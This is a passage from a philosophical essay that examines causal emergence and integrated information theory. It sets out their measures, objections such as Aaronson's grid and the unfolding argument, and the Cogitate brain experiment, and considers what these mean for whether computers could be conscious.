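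We could avoid the division by using sufficiency and necessity directly. The average sufficiency of the fine states is 0.5, because A leads to any particular next state only a third of the time, while G is certain to lead to G. However, this comparison changes the effect as well as the cause, and A is also certain to lead to G. A is not necessary for G, because B would also have led to it. This is a numerical version of List and Menzies's point about exact voltages, and here too the coarse cause does nothing that the fine states don't do.

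Hoel accepts that the coarse descriptions in his models reduce completely to the fine ones, but he holds that the gains in sufficiency and necessity do not, and that each scale really contributes causal power. Yet anyone with the table for A, B, C and D can work out the table for G and D, including its scores, so the scores measure weak emergence.

The gains also depend on noise or convergence at the fine level. As Hoel says, they vanish if every fine-grained state leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one. Digital circuits have very little noise but plenty of convergence. An OR unit gives the same output for three of its four inputs, so grouping those three can produce a gain. A program could therefore score better than its hardware, but the four-state system could also show a gain, even though it has no program and can't do anything interesting.

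The number of possible groupings grows so quickly that nobody can check them all in a large system. *Emergence* (2025) notes that users of the original theory have to choose how to group states beforehand. Even so, Brennan Klein and others have applied Hoel's measures to networks of interacting proteins from more than 1,800 species, and generally found more causal emergence in many-celled organisms than in single-celled ones.

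### Integrated information

Integrated information theory starts from experience rather than from machines. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) holds that every experience exists for its subject, is specific, is a unity, and has definite limits and a structure. The paper translates each feature into a condition on the causal powers of whatever physical system has the experience. For example, because an experience is a unity, the system must affect itself in a way that doesn't reduce to what its separate parts do.

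They test for this by cutting the system up on paper:

1. Choose a set of units in their current state, and treat everything else as background.
2. Find the next state that the current state does most to bring about, and the earlier state that would do most to explain it.
3. Divide the units into parts and replace some of the signals between the parts with random noise. A cut can block signals in one direction or in both.
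4. Work out how much the cut weakens the link to the next state and the link to the earlier one, and take the smaller loss.
5. Repeat this for every possible cut, and find the one that makes the least difference relative to the number of connections it could affect.

The loss across that cut is the system's integrated information, *φ*<sub>s</sub>. For the link to the next state, the loss is

*φ*<sub>e</sub> = *p* × log<sub>2</sub>(*p* / *p*<sub>cut</sub>),

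where *p* is the probability of the next state without the cut and *p*<sub>cut</sub> is its probability with it. If the current state makes the next one certain, and a cut reduces that to an even chance, the loss is 1 × log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1. (If the cut makes the next state more likely, the loss counts as zero.)

The theory uses *φ*<sub>s</sub> to decide which sets of units are conscious. A separate quantity, Φ, is the sum of the integrated information in all the causes and effects that the system's subsets have within it, and in the overlaps among them. Albantakis and colleagues identify Φ with the quantity of consciousness.

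Looking for the least damaging cut is a sensible way to test whether something is really one thing. Two people on the telephone each have a highly integrated brain, and cutting through either brain would do great damage. Cutting the connection between them would do very little, which is a good reason to count two minds rather than one.

### Why one-way systems score zero

In the exclusive-or network, the OR and NAND units send signals to the AND unit, which sends nothing back. A cut that blocks signals from the AND unit to the other two therefore makes no difference, so the network has a *φ*<sub>s</sub> of zero. So does every feedforward system, in which signals pass from one stage to the next and never return. To score above zero, a system must have a route along its connections from every unit to every other unit. Two units that copy each other's last value meet this condition, and any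 cut between them makes some difference.

Albantakis and colleagues justify this by saying that if some units can't affect the rest of a system, or can't be affected by it, then they aren't really part of it from the system's own perspective. That is reasonable if we are looking for something that exists for itself. But the exclusive-or network clearly has a power that none of its parts has, and it still gets the lowest possible score. So "the causal power of the whole" can mean either the whole's power over other things, such as turning on a lamp when its inputs differ, or its power over itself as a whole. The exclusive-or network has only the first kind. Someone who thinks that understanding Chinese is an ability to answer questions will be interested in that kind, but integrated information theory measures only the second.

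### Only the most integrated system counts

Overlapping sets of units can all score above zero. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues, a system of three units, *a*, *b* and *c*, scores 0.13, the pair *a* and *b* scores 0.17, and *a* alone scores 0.04. The theory's exclusion rule counts only the pair as a possible bearer of experience, because no set that overlaps it scores higher. The same rule determines whether the relevant units are neurons, groups of neurons or something smaller, and over what length of time to consider them.

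This gives a definite answer to the boundary problem, but the answer counts against the systems reply, at least for consciousness. The operator's brain is presumably far more integrated than the operator together with his paper and rule book. The room overlaps with his brain, so it can't be conscious as well. Memorising the rules doesn't help, since the theory doesn't allow a second mind to share neurons with a more integrated one.

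Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, report the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch's argument that the rule makes a system's consciousness depend on things outside the system, although experience is supposed to be intrinsic. Under the rule, if a larger system that included your brain became more integrated than your brain, you would stop being a separate subject. Barrett and colleagues answer that "intrinsic" need only mean independent of any outside observer's point of view. That removes the contradiction, but you would still stop being a separate subject.

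Supporters of the theory also conclude that only what truly exists can cause anything. *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* explains that, on the theory's assumptions, anything that isn't a maximally integrated system doesn't "truly exist", and exists at best from the perspective of some conscious being. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) argues that when a person decides to raise a hand, the decision causes the movement and the neurons do not. On this view, a rock that rolls down a hill and hits an empty car isn't a genuine cause either, because it is only a heap of much smaller things that hang together.

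Kim feared that physical parts would do all the causing and leave none for the mind. In *Only what exists can cause*, the mind does all the causing instead. The paper still agrees that a detailed enough model of someone's neurons could predict what she will do over the next few seconds, but it distinguishes prediction from causation. Its example is two parallel rows of dominoes that start falling together, where the fall of a domino in one row predicts the fall of its counterpart in the other without causing it.

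The distinction is correct, but the dominoes don't support the conclusion. We know that one row doesn't move the other because knocking a domino out of the first row leaves the second unaffected. However, if we silence the neurons that carry a decision to raise a hand, the hand stays down, so by the usual test of intervention the neurons do cause the movement. The theory itself relies on such interventions, because its calculations begin with what each unit would do if we set the states of the others. It uses the neurons as a basis for calculation but denies that they exist in their own right. That denial is a metaphysical thesis, which no measurement of integration could establish.

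### A computer that simulates four gates

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to a small computer. They compared a system of simple logic gates with a stored-program computer that simulates it, so that the two do the same thing. *Only what exists can cause* gives the sizes and the outcome:

| | System | Computer simulating it |
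|---|---|---|
| Logic gates | 4 | 117 |
| *φ*<sub>s</sub> of the whole | Above zero | Zero |
| Parts that score above zero separately | None that count, because the whole scores highest | Memory registers and the clock, among others |
| What the causal structure depends on | How the four gates affect one another | The computer's own wiring, whatever it simulates |

The computer is nearly thirty times larger than the system it simulates, but on this theory it breaks up into small pieces rather than forming a single whole. Each piece has a trivial causal structure that would be the same if the computer were simulating something else. Findlay and colleagues argue that this is true whatever the simulated system does, and conclude that a computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in our brains, without having our experiences.

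This is less surprising given how strictly the theory treats one-way connections. If a clock drives a computer's other gates and nothing drives the clock, the whole computer scores zero for that reason alone.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* reports that Chalmers has asked why a conventional computer shouldn't be conscious on this theory, since the theory applies to every subsystem at every level of description, and at least one of them should score above zero. Some subsystems do, including the registers and the clock, but these are not the simulated gates. The simulated gates are harder to dismiss, because at a coarser level of description the computer contains something that behaves like four interacting gates. Albantakis and colleagues limit such descriptions by requiring a coarse unit to be more integrated than any smaller system within it, since otherwise, they say, we could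 "make something out of nothing". A simulated gate is unlikely to meet this condition, because it consists of a few bits of memory and whatever circuits happen to be updating them.

For Kanai and Ma, a simulation can share the organisation of what it simulates if its states respond to interventions in the right way. In integrated information theory, what physically holds those states together also matters, and this is its greatest difference from a computational theory. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that an artificial silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were similar enough to a natural brain's, so the theory isn't a form of biological naturalism. But the silicon brain would need the physical connections, which no program could supply.

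The comparison assumes that logic gates are the smallest relevant units. Barrett and colleagues point out that people have calculated these quantities only for toy systems whose units have no internal structure. Actual gates contain transistors, which contain atoms, and the theory requires us to search all those levels for the highest score, which nobody has done for a physical computer or even for four physical gates.

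### Grids that score high

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a common-sense test for any theory of which physical systems are conscious. The theory should count people as conscious, dogs and horses as somewhat less so, and rocks, livers and existing computers as not conscious. He argued that integrated information theory fails this test because its measure would assign an enormous value to a large enough version of a simple circuit for correcting errors in data. According to the theory, that circuit would be far more conscious than any human.

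Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page rebuttal, which Aaronson published with his own reply in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that a large flat grid of simple units would be conscious and did not try to lower its score. He argued that our intuitions about such things deserve little trust.

The advice about the wall is partly serious, because the theory offers an explanation of why visual experience seems spread out in space. In a grid where each unit affects its neighbours, every connected patch of units has irreducible causes and effects, and these patches overlap and contain one another just as regions of the visual field do. Parts of the visual cortex are wired roughly this way. If that is why a blank wall looks extended, then perhaps a grid outside a brain also experiences bare extension.

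Barrett and colleagues offer a more conciliatory defence. They agree that Φ grows without limit as an inactive grid gets larger, but deny that this makes the grid very conscious in any ordinary sense. Its experience would be of an empty space, without even the passing of time, and would never change. They suggest replacing the single number with several: the average of Φ over time, how much the contents of experience vary, and how complex those contents are. An inactive grid would score high on average Φ, zero on variation and close to zero on complexity.

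This makes the consequence easier to accept, but it changes the theory, since Albantakis and colleagues say that Φ *is* the quantity of consciousness. It also works best for a grid that is doing nothing, whereas Aaronson's circuit was built to process data, so its states would vary. Barrett and colleagues could still say that its experience would be monotonous. They admit that a grid having any consciousness at all may be a problem, though a smaller one than Aaronson supposed.

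The inactive grid also bears on whether consciousness belongs to a system or to a process. Aramendia Muneta (2024), in *Process, Consciousness, and Integrated Information*, argues that it belongs to a process, because experiences take time, and a visual experience needs around a tenth of a second to form. He adds that integration requires a process that changes itself, with variables linked in closed loops. A positive score does require closed loops, but they can exist without any activity in them, and an inactive grid has a high score because of what its units *could* do to one another. The theory therefore measures a property of a system in a particular state, and the system can have that property when no process of the kind Aramendia Muneta describes is occurring.

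### The unfolding argument

Suppose two units copy each other's last value, starting with 1 and 0, and a lamp shows the value of the first. The lamp goes on, off, on, off. Suppose instead that the lamp shows the value of the leftmost unit in a row of ten, which start with the values 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. At each step, every unit takes the value of its neighbour on the right. The lamp does the same thing for ten steps. The pair is a loop and scores above zero, while the row is feedforward and scores zero.

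The same trick works for systems with inputs. Kanai and Ma's circuit with a new copy of each variable for every step is an example. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and others used this to argue against integrated information theory, along roughly these lines:

1. For any recurrent system, meaning one with loops, there could be a feedforward system that responds identically to every input over any limited period.
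2. According to the theory, the recurrent system may be conscious, but the feedforward one is not.
3. Scientists find out whether someone is conscious from what that person says and does.
4. The two systems say and do the same things, so no experiment could show that the theory is right about the difference between them.

They concluded that theories based on causal structure are either false or beyond the reach of science. If we believed the feedforward system's reports, we would have to call such a theory false, and if we didn't, we couldn't test it.

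*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* shows three circuits that are even more alike. Each counts pulses from 0 to 7 and then starts again. They produce the same outputs and go through the same overall states in the same order, but the theory still assigns them different causal structures.

Supporters of the theory deny that systems which behave alike must be alike in experience. *What we are is more than what we do* says that consciousness is a matter of "being", not "doing", so no test of function can settle whether a system has it. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun also replied in 2019 that a science of consciousness should go beyond functionalism and behaviourism.

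They are entitled to reject the assumption, as Searle did, and few people would say that a recording of a scream is in pain. But the unfolding argument is mainly about evidence, and if behaviour is our only way of checking a theory of consciousness, it doesn't help much to say that consciousness isn't behaviour. The better reply is that we can test the theory on humans, whose reports we have good reason to trust, and then extrapolate to other systems. Albantakis and colleagues describe their method this way. No human we test will have an unfolded brain. Unfolding one second of brain activity would take about 86 trillion units, because each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would need a new copy for every millisecond.

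However, experiments on people can't settle whether computers are conscious. In people, the right causal loops and the right functions always occur together, so the experiments can't show which of the two matters. Functionalists have a similar difficulty. A functionalist may predict that an unfolded brain would be conscious, but she would count its saying so as confirmation, and her opponents wouldn't. The theory's conclusion about computers therefore rests on its starting claims about experience and on how those claims are translated into physical conditions.

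### Testing the theory on brains

Nobody has measured *φ*<sub>s</sub> or Φ, even in people. Barrett and colleagues argue that nobody could, because the formulas don't yet apply to real physical systems. The formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present one. For most ways of dividing a brain into units, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formulas have no unique answer. They also assume that all states are equally likely to begin with, which makes no sense for a quantity such as voltage that can vary continuously without definite limits.

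Researchers have instead measured how the brain responds to a magnetic pulse. In one series of experiments, they recorded the electrical response across the scalp. The response spread widely and differed from place to place in people who were awake, but stayed near the site of the pulse and varied little in people who were in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. A score based on these responses, the perturbational complexity index, helps doctors assess patients with brain injuries who can't respond.

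This success is partly due to the theory, since it is hard to imagine anyone inventing the index without it. But Barrett and colleagues insist that the index is a *proxy* for Φ, not an approximation to it. An approximation has some limit on its error, and the index has none. The results also fit rival theories.

In April 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a more direct test in *Nature*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of competing theories agree on their predictions before anyone collects the data. It compared integrated information theory with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the frontal regions playing a central part. The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They recorded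 brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

| | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the picture's content should show up | Mainly towards the back of the brain | In the frontal regions too |
| What should happen over time | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture does | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears |
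| What fitted | Some areas at the back did stay active for as long as the picture was there | Some of the content did show up in a frontal area |
| What didn't fit | Regions at the back did not stay synchronised with one another | The second burst was mostly missing, and the frontal regions carried little information about some features |

The missing synchronisation is evidence against integrated information theory, though not decisive, because on that theory lasting interaction among those regions should make them a single conscious whole. The prediction also relied on assumptions about how those regions are wired and what the recordings can detect, which the theory's supporters can question. Even a clear success would have supported only a claim about where in the brain experience arises, without confirming that Φ measures experience.

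The experiment has no direct bearing on whether running a program can make something conscious, because every participant had a living brain, with its loops and its functions. If the frontal bursts had appeared when predicted, a believer in strong AI might have wanted to program a computer to broadcast information in the same way, but Findlay and colleagues would still have given that computer a score of zero.
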